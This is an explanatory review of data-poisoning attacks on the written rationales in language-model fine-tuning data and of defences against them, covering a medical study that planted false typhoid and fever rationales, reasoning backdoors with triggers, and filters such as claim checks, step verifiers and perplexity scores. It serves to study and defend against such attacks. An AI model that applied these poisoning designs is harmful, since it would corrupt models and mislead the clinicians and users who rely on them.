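# Defences against poisoned reasoning in fine-tuning data: rationale verification, gradient-based detection and adversarial training

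## How poisoned rationales change a fine-tuned model

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data to damage or steer the model. Language models are open to this attack whenever their owners fine-tune them, that is, train them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The attacker usually needs little access. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, most research assumes an attacker who can add malicious examples to the training data but cannot touch the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

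Many fine-tuning examples now contain a rationale, the written reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. Developers include rationales because they teach a model to work through problems step by step, but rationales also give an attacker a place besides the answer to hide poisoned content. A dataset's owner can compare final answers with an answer key in seconds, whereas checking a rationale requires reading it and knowing the subject.

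In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used false medical rationales to lower a language model's accuracy on questions about fever. They proposed three defences but tested none of them. The first, "rationale verification through external knowledge bases", checks the claims in each rationale against a trusted source. The second, "gradient-based anomaly detection during training", looks for examples that push the model's parameters in an unusual direction. The third, "adversarial training with poisoned examples", deliberately trains the model on attack examples so that it learns to resist them. In the meantime, they advised individual researchers to validate training data by hand.

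### Why the model learns the reasoning as well as the answer

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. Software splits the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts them one at a time. At each position it has the prompt and all the correct tokens so far, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss adds up how badly it did. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, give the standard form, where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the rationale followed by those of the answer:

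loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to N

Training changes the parameters to make this number smaller by making the target tokens more probable. The formula doesn't distinguish the rationale from the answer, so training makes a false sentence in the middle of the rationale more probable, just as it does the answer letter at the end.

The rationale is also much longer than the answer. Standard training averages the loss over all output tokens, so long reasoning can outweigh a short final label, as Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They were training a safety filter and cared mostly about the label, so they averaged the loss separately for each part of the output. In the medical study, the answer was a single letter, while the shortest rationales averaged 38.6 Chinese characters and the longest 1,975.8.

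When the rationale comes before the answer, the model also learns to predict the answer from the rationale. If a false rationale argues well for a wrong answer, the answer is easy to predict from it, so the model learns mostly from the argument. If a correct answer follows the false rationale instead, the last few tokens train the model to reach the correct answer after bad reasoning.

Errors in rationales do not always do harm, though. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems from one of the open Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They sorted the solutions into 22,222 that reached the right answer and 25,778 that did not, and fine-tuned separate models on each set. On maths tests, the models trained only on wrong solutions had 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. One of the models was Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Xie and colleagues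 poisoned. After it trained on wrong solutions, its accuracy on those same problems rose by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 points for the version trained on correct solutions.

Their explanation is that this kind of training mostly teaches a model how to lay out an argument. That doesn't explain why the poisoned medical data worked. A plausible reason is that natural mistakes vary and roughly cancel out, while an attacker's falsehoods all concern one topic. Neither team compared scattered and concentrated errors on the same medical data, which would settle the question.

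### Four kinds of poison

Attacks differ in which parts of an example they change, and so in what a defender has any chance of noticing.

| Poison | What the attacker changes | What a defender could see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no rationale | The answer, or the question so that the answer no longer fits | A mismatch with the answer key, where a key exists |
| Wrong rationale, wrong answer | Both | The same mismatch, and false claims in the rationale |
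| Altered rationale, correct answer | The rationale only | At most, a false or odd passage in the rationale |
| Triggered backdoor in the reasoning | A trigger in the question, a planted step in the rationale and often the answer | A recurring word, phrase or style, the planted step, and often a wrong answer |

A wrong answer with no rationale looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. Xie and colleagues note that fine-tuning data from hospitals is prone to such mistakes, so a defender who finds one learns little about whether an attacker put it there.

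A rationale that argues for the wrong answer gives the defender more to find, but finding it can take expertise. One of the medical study's poisoned examples asks which fever pattern is most typical of typhoid. The correct answer is continued fever, in which the temperature stays high and barely varies. The poisoned answer is remittent fever, in which the temperature swings widely without returning to normal. In the shortest version of the rationale, typhoid is a severe infection whose toxins "cause thermoregulatory dysfunction with large fluctuations", so it "presents as remittent fever". The conclusion follows from the premise, since an illness with large temperature swings would show remittent fever. The only false claim is that typhoid produces such swings, and a reader who doesn't know that this is false will see a short, competent explanation. The defender couldn't have checked the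 answer against a key either, because a language model had written the fever questions from scratch and no key existed.

Correct-answer poisoning alters the rationale but leaves the question and the correct final answer unchanged. It is related to the clean-label attack, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines as one where a human labeller would judge every altered example to be correctly labelled. The usual quality check for rationales misses this kind of poisoning because it only tests whether the final answer matches the known answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), for example, used this check in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* to filter the rationales that commercial models wrote for their training set. The attack in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the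 core reasoning valid, so there is no error to find.

A defender who discards every faulty rationale will also discard a lot of unpoisoned data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) covers grade-school maths problems where a program can verify each rationale. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning, even without any attack.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Critical-CoT* (2026) describes a version in which each poisoned question contains the trigger and the response contains a malicious step that leads to an incorrect answer. (CoT is short for chain of thought, a common name for a written rationale.) The model learns to associate the trigger with the malicious step. Most earlier work on fine-tuning poison deals with backdoors, which are in principle the easiest kind of poison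 to spot because the trigger has to recur across the poisoned examples. However, a backdoor can work without two of the usual signs, an odd-looking trigger and a wrong answer. The trigger in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads like a normal, slightly stilted instruction, and the attack leaves the final answers correct. It only makes the reasoning longer, by a factor of more than 17 on one maths test, which wastes the victim's money and computing time.

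In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples containing a trigger can fail to produce a backdoor when a model trains on them alone, but produce a reliable one when the developer mixes in clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learns to associate the odd behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general. A defender who judges examples one at a time can therefore underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

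### The medical experiment

Xie and colleagues used the simplified Chinese branch of MedQA, a collection of five-option multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. They chose fever as the target because it is common and connects to many other medical concepts. They counted a question as fever-related if the Chinese word for fever appeared in it or in its options, which gave 183 fever questions and 3,243 others in the test set. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

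They first changed only the answers. They took 125 fever questions, replaced each correct answer with another option chosen at random, and added 2,000 correct examples on other subjects. Accuracy on fever questions was 79.8% both before and after training. In three further variants, a language model swapped the diseases, symptoms or organs in the question for others of the same type, to make the original answer wrong where possible. Accuracy on fever questions then rose slightly, to between 80.3% and 82.0%.

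Next, the team added rationales, using GLM-4.6, another language model, to write new fever questions with wrong answers and short rationales defending them. They mixed 125 of these with 1,300 correct examples that also had short rationales. They left fever out of the correct examples because correct fever examples partly offset the poison. This time fever accuracy fell to 71.6%.

| Fine-tuning data for Qwen3-4B-Base | Accuracy on fever questions | Accuracy on other questions |
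|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 125 changed answers, 2,000 correct examples | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| 1,300 correct examples with short rationales | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 125 poisoned rationales, 1,300 correct examples | 71.6% | 78.9% |

Xie and colleagues think a changed answer damages only the link between one question and one answer, which matters little to a model with a great many other links. A false rationale contains general claims, such as how typhoid behaves, that bear on many questions. Their explanation fits how the training loss works and may well be right.

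But the two tests differ in more than the rationale. Poisoned examples made up 5.8% of the data in the answer-only test and 8.8% in the rationale test. That gap could matter a good deal, because the same 125 poisoned rationales had almost no effect when the team doubled the correct examples to 2,600, leaving fever accuracy at 78.7%. Poisoned rationales might therefore also have had little effect at 5.8%. The questions also came from different sources, MedQA in one test and GLM-4.6 in the other.

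Other evidence suggests that false answers can do damage without rationales. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that training on false facts lowered accuracy in a later decision-making game in all eight models tested, by between 3.3 and 26.4 percentage points. In a half-billion-parameter model trained on false capital cities, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the true and false capitals led to different answers, but rose slightly where they led to the same answer. Random wrong options for 125 different exam questions push the model in no particular direction, so they are a weak test of what false answers can do. It is therefore safer to conclude from the medical result only that this answer-only attack failed at this dose.

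### How much weight the result can bear

The 8.2-point drop in fever accuracy amounts to 15 of the 183 questions. Fine-tuning on the 1,300 correct examples alone lowered accuracy to 79.2%, a loss of one question, so the poison accounts for about 14 of the 15.

The drop of 14 or 15 questions is statistically significant, though narrowly, by a rule of thumb in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. When two models answer the same questions, as they did here, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about as large. For 183 questions at an accuracy of around 76%, that is 3.2 points, so a difference needs to exceed roughly 6 points to be significant at the conventional 5% level. The threshold would be almost 9 points if the two scores came from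 separate sets of questions.

Chance in training also affects the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times with LoRA on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a spread of 7.7 points, nearly the size of the fever effect. Their models were larger, had a different architecture and reasoned in Greek, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But it does show why the single run per setting that Xie and colleagues report is weak evidence. Even the unmodified Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.6% on the fever questions when the team ran it on a different pair of graphics cards.

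The medical study's other runs are the best reply to this worry. Eight of them combined 1,300 correct examples with at least 125 poisoned ones, in varying mixtures, and their fever accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% for the model trained only on correct examples. An unlucky seed could explain one low score but is unlikely to explain eight, so the poison very probably lowered fever accuracy, though the size of the drop is much less certain.

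The attack may also have been less targeted than the percentages suggest. Compared with the model trained only on the correct examples, the poisoned model got 14 fewer fever questions right and about 70 fewer questions on other subjects, which make up much more of the test set. With 250 poisoned examples, accuracy fell slightly more on other subjects than on fever. Some of this spillover arises because the questions were sorted by a single word. A question about an infection counts as "other" if it doesn't contain the word for fever, and a question that mentions fever only incidentally can count as "fever".

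Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment on inflammation, and this is in some ways the more convincing result, because the test set has 577 inflammation questions. The attack needed more poison. With 125 poisoned examples accuracy went from 87.0% to 84.2%, and with 250 it reached 80.6%, a loss of 37 questions. By Wang's rule a difference of about 3 points would be significant on a test of that size. Accuracy on other questions fell by 3.5 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that inflammation took more poison because the model knew the subject better to begin with. The poisoned examples also differed, however: for inflammation a newer model, GLM-4.7, wrote wrong answers and rationales for existing MedQA questions, whereas the fever questions were new. (Anyone with the MedQA answer key could have caught the inflammation set.)

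The attack had no visible effect on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its accuracy on fever questions started at 65.6% and stayed between 65.6% and 66.1% with up to 500 poisoned examples. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the small model having little medical knowledge to corrupt. That is a guess, and a model that answers two thirds of five-option exam questions correctly has some knowledge to corrupt. They had no hardware for models above four billion parameters, so the positive result rests on one model, and this work doesn't show whether larger models are more or less vulnerable.

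The test procedure also limits what the result shows about reasoning. At test time, the model gave its chosen option first, with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off, so it never wrote out a false argument and then followed it to a wrong answer. The experiment shows that training on false explanations changed the model's immediate answers. Xie and colleagues say that the model's "reasoning process" about fever was damaged, but this is an inference, which they could have checked by reading the explanations the model produced after answering.

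### When the poison stays in the reasoning

Xie and colleagues did not test false rationales paired with correct answers, though they mention that a stealthier attacker would want this combination. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had tried a version of it some months earlier in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, and it worked much less well than one might expect.

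Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 clean worked problems plus some poisoned ones. Each poisoned rationale starts on the problem in the prompt, then drifts to a different problem and solves that one, while the question and final answer stay clean. The researchers call this decomposed reasoning poison because each example teaches only one link between two problems, and the trained model can chain several links together. The problem itself triggers the behaviour, so the attack needs no special trigger word.

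The poison affected the model's rationales more than its final answers. At the highest dose, 17.4% of the training data, 63.75% of the rationales on 400 test prompts ended up addressing the wrong problem, compared with 14% of the final answers. At a dose of 5.7%, the figures were 10.25% and 3.25%.

Foerster and colleagues give two explanations. Sometimes the model identifies the inconsistency and reasons its way back to the original problem, but they counted only 17 clear cases of this in 680 outputs. Far more often, the model ignores the rationale when it answers. Models of this type separate the rationale from the answer with special tokens, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to use poisoned logic in the first section and normal logic in the second. They also concede that this outcome is perhaps to be expected, because every poisoned example ended in a correct answer and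 so trained the model to answer correctly despite the rationale.

A model's answers can also stay accurate while its rationales become invalid even when no attack targets the content of the training rationales. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained models on rationales with a tenth of the tokens in some sentences shuffled at random. The models kept nearly all their accuracy, but none of the rationales they wrote passed verification.

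Taken with the medical study, this suggests that a false rationale does most damage to answers when it comes with a false answer. Correct-answer poisoning can still do harm, because a doctor or student who reads the rationale will see the diverted version in most cases. The result may also be specific to attacks that try to change a calculation, where the model has strong prior knowledge to draw on. Chaudhari and colleagues report success rates above 70% for attacks meant to make models insert things like advertisements into responses on unrelated topics. Tests of a defence therefore need to examine rationales and final answers separately, since a model can appear unaffected on one and be badly affected on the other.

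### Measuring an attack and a defence

Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. The rate depends on what counts as success. Foerster and colleagues report a rate of 63.75% for one model when they look at its rationale and 14% when they look at its answer. Liu and colleagues count a success whenever the trigger makes the reasoning more than twice as long as the normal median, so their near-perfect rates are hard to compare with those in other papers.

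The success rates of some attacks also need to be compared with a baseline. Xie and colleagues report accuracy but no attack success rate. If any wrong answer to a fever question counts as a success, the rate is 28.4% for the poisoned model and 20.2% for the original model, so only the difference of 8.2 percentage points can be attributed to the attack.

Two other numbers describe a filter that tries to catch poisoned examples before training. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Most filters give each example a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

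Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to flag logical inconsistencies in their training data. On one set of problems, it flagged 63.8% of the poisoned examples but also 43.9% of the clean ones, because clean rationales contain many false starts and detours.

Suppose a filter with those two rates had screened the medical dataset, which had 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples. It would have removed about 80 poisoned examples and 571 correct ones, leaving 45 poisoned and 729 correct. The poisoned share of the data would have fallen from 8.8% to 5.8%. The developer could not tell from the two rates whether that is low enough to protect the model, and would have to fine-tune on the remaining examples and test the model again.

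## Checking the claims in a rationale against a knowledge source

A claim check compares a rationale's claims with a source the developer trusts, such as a textbook, a clinical guideline or a database of medical facts. It is the most direct defence against a false rationale because it tests for the falsehood itself. It also works on one example at a time, so it does not depend on a trigger recurring across the dataset.

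No published study appears to have tested claim checking on poisoned training rationales, or to have trained a model on a poisoned fine-tuning set after filtering it this way. The evidence comes from related tasks: screening text that medical models produce, choosing among a model's candidate answers, and finding errors that researchers planted in worked solutions.

### From a rationale to a verdict

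The checker, usually a language model with a search tool, first splits the rationale into single claims, because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a reasoning step as a factual error if even one of its claims is wrong or lacks support in established knowledge. A step that repeats an earlier falsehood counts as another error, but a step isn't wrong merely because an earlier one was.

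The checker then rewrites each claim in a form it can look up. To search documents, it writes a sentence that makes sense on its own, such as "the most typical fever pattern in typhoid is remittent fever". To query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as subject, relation and object, it writes a triple such as (typhoid, typical fever pattern, remittent fever).

Rewriting can strip out context that the claim needs. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), which tests a detector for planted misinformation, reports that when documents were bare claims of 8 to 12 words, about 70% of factuality scores were an inconclusive 0.5. The researchers fixed this by adding the question and a verdict to each claim. The typhoid question, for example, asks for the *most typical* pattern. Without those words, "typhoid presents as remittent fever" might be true of some patients, and a source that describes the usual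 pattern wouldn't strictly contradict it.

The next step is to retrieve evidence for the claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that searches clinical guidelines, drug reference texts, a knowledge graph with about 2.1 million entities, and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. A smaller model then classifies each retrieved passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. That model was right 89.3% of the time on a medical validation set. If its errors were independent, it would judge all the claims in a ten-claim rationale correctly only 32% of the time.

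Finally, the checker combines the verdicts and keeps, drops or repairs the example. Repairing a false claim also means changing whatever follows from it. If the typhoid rationale is corrected to say that the temperature barely varies, its conclusion must change to continued fever, and so must the answer. The developer then gets a new, correct example, which is better than dropping the old one because correct fever examples partly offset the poison in the medical study. However, a language model usually does the rewriting, and its mistakes then enter the training set.

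### Claims that the source does not cover

The most important choice is how to treat claims that the source doesn't cover. If the checker counts them as false, it will catch inventions that the source never mentions, but it will also reject every true claim that the source omits. Letting them pass keeps those true claims, but also keeps any falsehood that the source doesn't explicitly contradict. There are many such falsehoods, because reference works mostly record what is true.

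In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data that included machine-written medical misinformation, then checked the models' output against a knowledge graph. GPT-4 extracted triples from each passage, and software matched each triple to the nearest concepts and relations in BIOS, a graph compiled automatically from PubMed papers. The team used a trimmed version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. The check counted a claim as false if the graph didn't contain the matched triple.

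The check detected 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.857. These figures don't measure how well it works on training rationales. NYU Langone, the team's own institution, presents the method as a way to monitor model outputs in near-real time.

The false positive rate is much less impressive, at about 56%. The team's tables don't give it, but the other figures and the overall accuracy of 78.1% imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. An F1 score hides a high false positive rate when most of the test material is harmful.

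The team also tried the UMLS Metathesaurus, a US National Institutes of Health database that links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. It contains few other relations, so it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. With this sparser source, the detection rate rose to 94.5%, but the implied false positive rate was about 92%, because the check flags claims that are missing from the source even when they are true.

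| Source for the check | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged (calculated) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 91.9% | about 56% | 0.857 |
| UMLS | 94.5% | about 92% | 0.818 |

In a further test, the team sampled true triples directly from BIOS and scrambled some to make false ones. The F1 score for single triples was 0.993, compared with 0.805 for triples that GPT-4 had extracted from prose. The lookup therefore works almost perfectly when the graph covers every true claim and the claims use its vocabulary. The lower score on prose comes from gaps in the graph and from turning ordinary sentences into triples.

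If the BIOS check performed equally well on the medical study's 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples, it would remove about 115 of the poisoned ones, but also about 734 of the correct ones, more than half. That would leave 10 poisoned examples in a set of 576, or 1.7%, which is probably few enough to stop the attack. When Xie and colleagues used 63 poisoned and 650 correct examples, fever accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 77.1%, a loss of five questions.

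Accuracy on poisoned rationales could be better or worse than the reported numbers. The poisoned articles in Alber and colleagues' study contained overt misinformation, whereas a poisoned rationale can place one false claim among several true ones, which is harder to catch. But the screened text came from small models, and some of the passages that human reviewers judged harmless may have contained ordinary mistakes that deserved a flag.

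A knowledge graph records that a drug treats a disease but seldom that it doesn't, so Alber and colleagues reversed the verdict for negative claims. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is marked true because BIOS has no triple listing aspirin as a treatment for it. This rule also accepts a false denial whenever the graph lacks the fact being denied. A developer who treats positive claims as suspicious when they are missing from the graph should do the same for negative claims.

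A reasonable compromise is to drop or repair a rationale only when the source contradicts it, and to send claims the source does not cover to a second source or a human reviewer only if the conclusion depends on them. This limits the reviewer's workload, because most of the uncovered claims in a long rationale are background detail.

### The typhoid example at three lengths

Xie and colleagues give short, medium and long rationales for their poisoned typhoid example, all defending remittent fever when the correct answer is continued fever. The table shows how a claim check might classify the claims in these rationales, assuming the knowledge source gives the standard textbook account. The verdicts are illustrative, since nobody has run the check.

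| Rationale | Probably supported | Probably not covered | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Typhoid is a severe infection; its toxins disturb temperature control | None | The temperature fluctuates widely; the fever is remittent |
| Medium | Typhoid is a systemic infection; *Salmonella* Typhi causes it; bacteria enter the blood; temperature control suffers | Toxin release comes in bursts | The temperature varies by more than 1°C in a day; the fever is remittent |
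| Long | The traditional view is sustained fever; bacterial toxins make immune cells release signalling proteins; wide swings that stay above normal are remittent fever; untreated patients can develop intestinal bleeding or perforation | Modern studies reveal a more complex mechanism; the signalling proteins come in pulses that follow bacterial growth cycles; complications make the temperature less stable | The temperature varies by more than 2°C in a day; remittent fever is more common than sustained fever |

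The short rationale is the easiest to detect because half of its claims are false, and one directly states the false link between typhoid and remittent fever. A checker with the relevant textbook page should reject it, but one with only a knowledge graph might not, because the graph may link typhoid to fever in general and contain nothing about fever patterns.

All three versions of the rationale contain two false claims, but the longer ones add more true and unverifiable claims, so the contradicted share falls from two in four to two in seven and then two in nine. A checker that averages its verdicts would therefore rate the longest version as the most reliable, even though all three lead to the same wrong answer. Judging a rationale by its worst claim avoids this, but it also rejects more good rationales, because each extra claim is another chance for a wrong verdict.

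The long version also makes its contradictions look excusable. It begins with the "traditional views" that typhoid causes a sustained fever, then rejects them in favour of "modern clinical observations and pathophysiological studies". A checker that searches for the textbook fact will find it in the rationale. If the checker also notices that the conclusion conflicts with the textbook, the rationale already contains an explanation, which is that the textbook is out of date. That is sometimes true in medicine, so a checker can't reject every claim of this kind. But the long rationale names no study, and it would be sensible to let a rationale overrule the trusted source only if it cites something the checker can open and read.

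Fortunately for defenders, the best evidence of harm is for short poisoned rationales. Xie and colleagues used short rationales in their main experiments because long ones did damage even when they were correct. Fine-tuning on 1,300 correct examples with long rationales lowered fever accuracy to 68.9%. In their only test of medium-length poisoned rationales, a model trained on 2,000 correct examples scored 73.2% on fever questions, and one also trained on 115 poisoned examples scored 68.9%. The difference is eight questions out of 183, which could easily be chance. They report no test of long poisoned rationales.

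### Verifiers that look up each step

A second line of work trains a step verifier, a model that scores each step of a rationale, and gives it documents to check the steps against. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) retrieved guidelines and medical literature for each question and had a large language model use them to mark every reasoning step as right or wrong. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on those marks. The verifier gives a whole rationale the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one bad step is enough to give the rationale a low score.

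Medical experts marked 180 steps from six questions. Their marks correlated with the large model's at 0.74 on easier questions and 0.71 on harder ones. A common alternative judges a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the correct answer. On the harder questions, this method's correlation with the experts' marks was only 0.31 to 0.34. However, the sample is small, and the large model had the advantage of being given the correct answer. A developer with a suspect dataset may not know the correct answer, and supplying the dataset's own answer could bias the marks in favour of poisoned reasoning.

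Most published results for these verifiers concern picking the best of many candidate answers. On MedQA, a medical model called Meerkat-8B averaged 66.65% with a single answer and 76.04% by majority vote over 64 answers. Weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised this to 80.35%, so the verifier contributed about 4 points of the 14-point gain.

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can run several searches as it works through a rationale. With its help, a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MedQA rose from 60.96% to 75.26%, compared with 66.38% for a plain majority vote. But in a comparison that separated the effects of training and searching, searching added only about one point. The same model scored 69.60% with a verifier trained without search and 70.54% with one trained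 with search, and a second model showed a similar gap. The verifier apparently already contained most of the knowledge needed for these exam questions. Searching may help more with obscure facts, but this result is a reason not to assume that a verifier catches errors because it retrieves evidence.

Yun and colleagues also used their verifier to filter training data, which is close to a data-level defence. They had a model write several rationales for each training question, then fine-tuned it on those the verifier ranked highest. Its average accuracy for a single answer fell from 68.79% to 67.22%, although its accuracy with verifier-weighted voting rose from 78.24% to 79.18%. None of the data was poisoned, so the experiment provides little evidence about protection against poisoning. The results suggest that choosing rationales this way won't by itself make a model more accurate.

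*MedCEG* (2025) reports a different quality check on training rationales, which measures how much of a source paper's key evidence appears in the rationale. Across 1,000 examples derived from published papers, the average was 82%. This score doesn't penalise additions, so a rationale could include all the key evidence, add one false claim and still score 100%.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best figures on how many errors a medical verifier catches. They planted errors in 6,500 medical rationales, and 86 physicians reviewed the benchmark's material. The released version of Med-PRM flagged 83.8% of the wrong steps, but it scored only 56.1 out of 100 on a measure that weights recognising wrong and correct steps equally. About a third of the steps in these rationales were wrong, so the two figures imply that it accepted fewer than half of the correct steps. The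 rationales averaged about nine steps, so a developer who dropped every rationale with a flagged step would probably lose most of the good data. Raising the threshold for flagging a step would keep some of that data but miss more errors.

### Where looking things up fails

Some rationales reach a bad conclusion from true premises. Suppose the premises are that aspirin helps prevent blood clots, that clots cause many strokes, and that this patient is having a stroke, and the conclusion is to give aspirin. That advice is dangerous if the patient's stroke comes from a bleed. *VeriLLMed* (2026) describes a tool that tries to catch bad inferences by checking whether a biomedical graph supports the link between one step and the next. This helps when the link is false, but it would help less here, because a graph may well link stroke to aspirin, and the mistake is in applying that link to this patient.

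The aspirin rationale also leaves out the brain scan that would have ruled out a bleed. A claim check would miss this omission because it looks up only what the rationale states. Even a verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained specifically on their planted errors found only 53.4% of missing prerequisites and 68.8% of missing safety checks, compared with 97.5% of altered numbers.

To catch omissions, the checker needs a list of what a proper rationale must contain. *Beyond Outcome Verification* covers one task that has such a list, assessing bias in medical studies. Guidelines set the criteria and the order of decisions, so ordinary software can check each step. Models trained with these checks achieved F1 scores up to 20% higher than those of the best existing models. Most medical questions have no such fixed procedure.

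Other false claims concern the particular case. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the altered rationale contains an invented blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis. No textbook records this patient's results, so the checker has to compare the claim with the question. This is easy, but the procedure has to include it. The same comparison offers the best chance of catching the poison that Foerster and colleagues tested, in which the rationale switches to solving a different problem and may not state anything false.

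Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. When a second group of physicians independently marked 5,763 steps from altered rationales for Zheng and colleagues, the two sets of marks agreed on 84.7% of the steps. A checker is unlikely to agree with any one physician more often than that. Checking is harder still where treatment is changing quickly, because a correct rationale may contradict an outdated source.

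Many fine-tuning datasets have no suitable knowledge source. A hospital that trains a model on its own admission procedures, or a company that trains one on past customer complaints, may have no better record of the facts than the dataset it wants to check.

Finally, an attacker may poison the knowledge source. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) gave models misleading medical passages along with exam questions, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%. Misleading chains of reasoning lowered it less, from 86.2% to 59.1%. Both experiments added the misleading text when the models were answering and left the training data unchanged. But a verifier that checks claims against retrieved passages is in much the same position as those models, and misleading passages caused the larger drop.

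Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ADMIT* that a few planted passages could mislead automated fact-checkers even when credible evidence was also present. Knowledge graphs may also be vulnerable if software compiles them from the literature, as with BIOS. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether machine-written text could corrupt such graphs.

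For systems that retrieve documents when they answer, Xie and colleagues recommend a private or hand-curated collection, usually drawn from textbooks or internal medical records. The same advice applies to a claim check. A small, closed collection is harder to poison, but it also covers less, so more of the true claims in the training data will lack support.

### Checking only the final answer

Comparing each example's final answer with a trusted key takes much less work than checking the claims in its rationale, and it produces false positives only where the key is wrong or an answer is badly formatted. Chaudhari and colleagues note that most earlier attacks on written reasoning end in an incorrect answer, so they are comparatively easy to detect this way.

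When an answer key is available, checking answers against it is clearly a better defence against wrong-answer poison than checking the rationale's claims. If the key gives continued fever, a typhoid answer fails the check however persuasive its long rationale is. The claim check becomes useful when there is no key, as with the medical study's fever questions.

A developer who generates questions can prepare for claim checks by recording each question's source. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds medical questions from triples in a knowledge graph. A language model then judges whether the question, answer and explanation are correct and whether the original triple supports them. Having the triple removes the need to search for the right evidence, which is the hardest part of a claim check, although the triple may not cover everything in the explanation. Someone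 who downloads another group's dataset won't usually have the triples.

The answer check misses all correct-answer poisoning, whereas a claim check at least has a chance when the altered rationale contains a false statement.

A developer can combine the two checks by first comparing answers with the key and discarding mismatches, then running the slower check on examples that passed or have no key. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Yun and colleagues put the cost of their verifier's training data, including machine-written step labels, at less than $20. Losing good examples is a bigger worry, and so is the origin of the key. If the key came from the same supplier as the dataset, whoever altered the answers could have altered the key to match.

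## Using a model to judge the reasoning

Where no trusted source exists, a developer can have a language model judge each rationale. Perplexity filters measure how predictable the text is, consistency raters score how coherent the reasoning is, and step verifiers estimate whether each step is correct. These methods don't need a reference source, so they work on any dataset. But they miss a false claim unless it makes the text look unusual or conflicts with something the judging model learned in training.

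### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs each example, or just its rationale, through a language model and records the probability the model assigned to each token. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)), summed over t = 1 to N

The sum has the same form as the training loss, but it comes from a model that hasn't trained on the suspect data. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

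*BhashaGuard* (2026), which tests defences for Hindi-language models, flags everything that scores above the 95th percentile of clean validation text. This sets the false positive rate at about 5% if the clean part of the suspect data resembles the validation text.

The method assumes that poison reads unnaturally, and some of it does. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used undisguised poisoned text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. But poison written by a language model is usually fluent. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign ones, so a filter for high perplexity would mostly remove clean data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a similar filter with a 5% false positive rate caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples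 on one task and none on two others.

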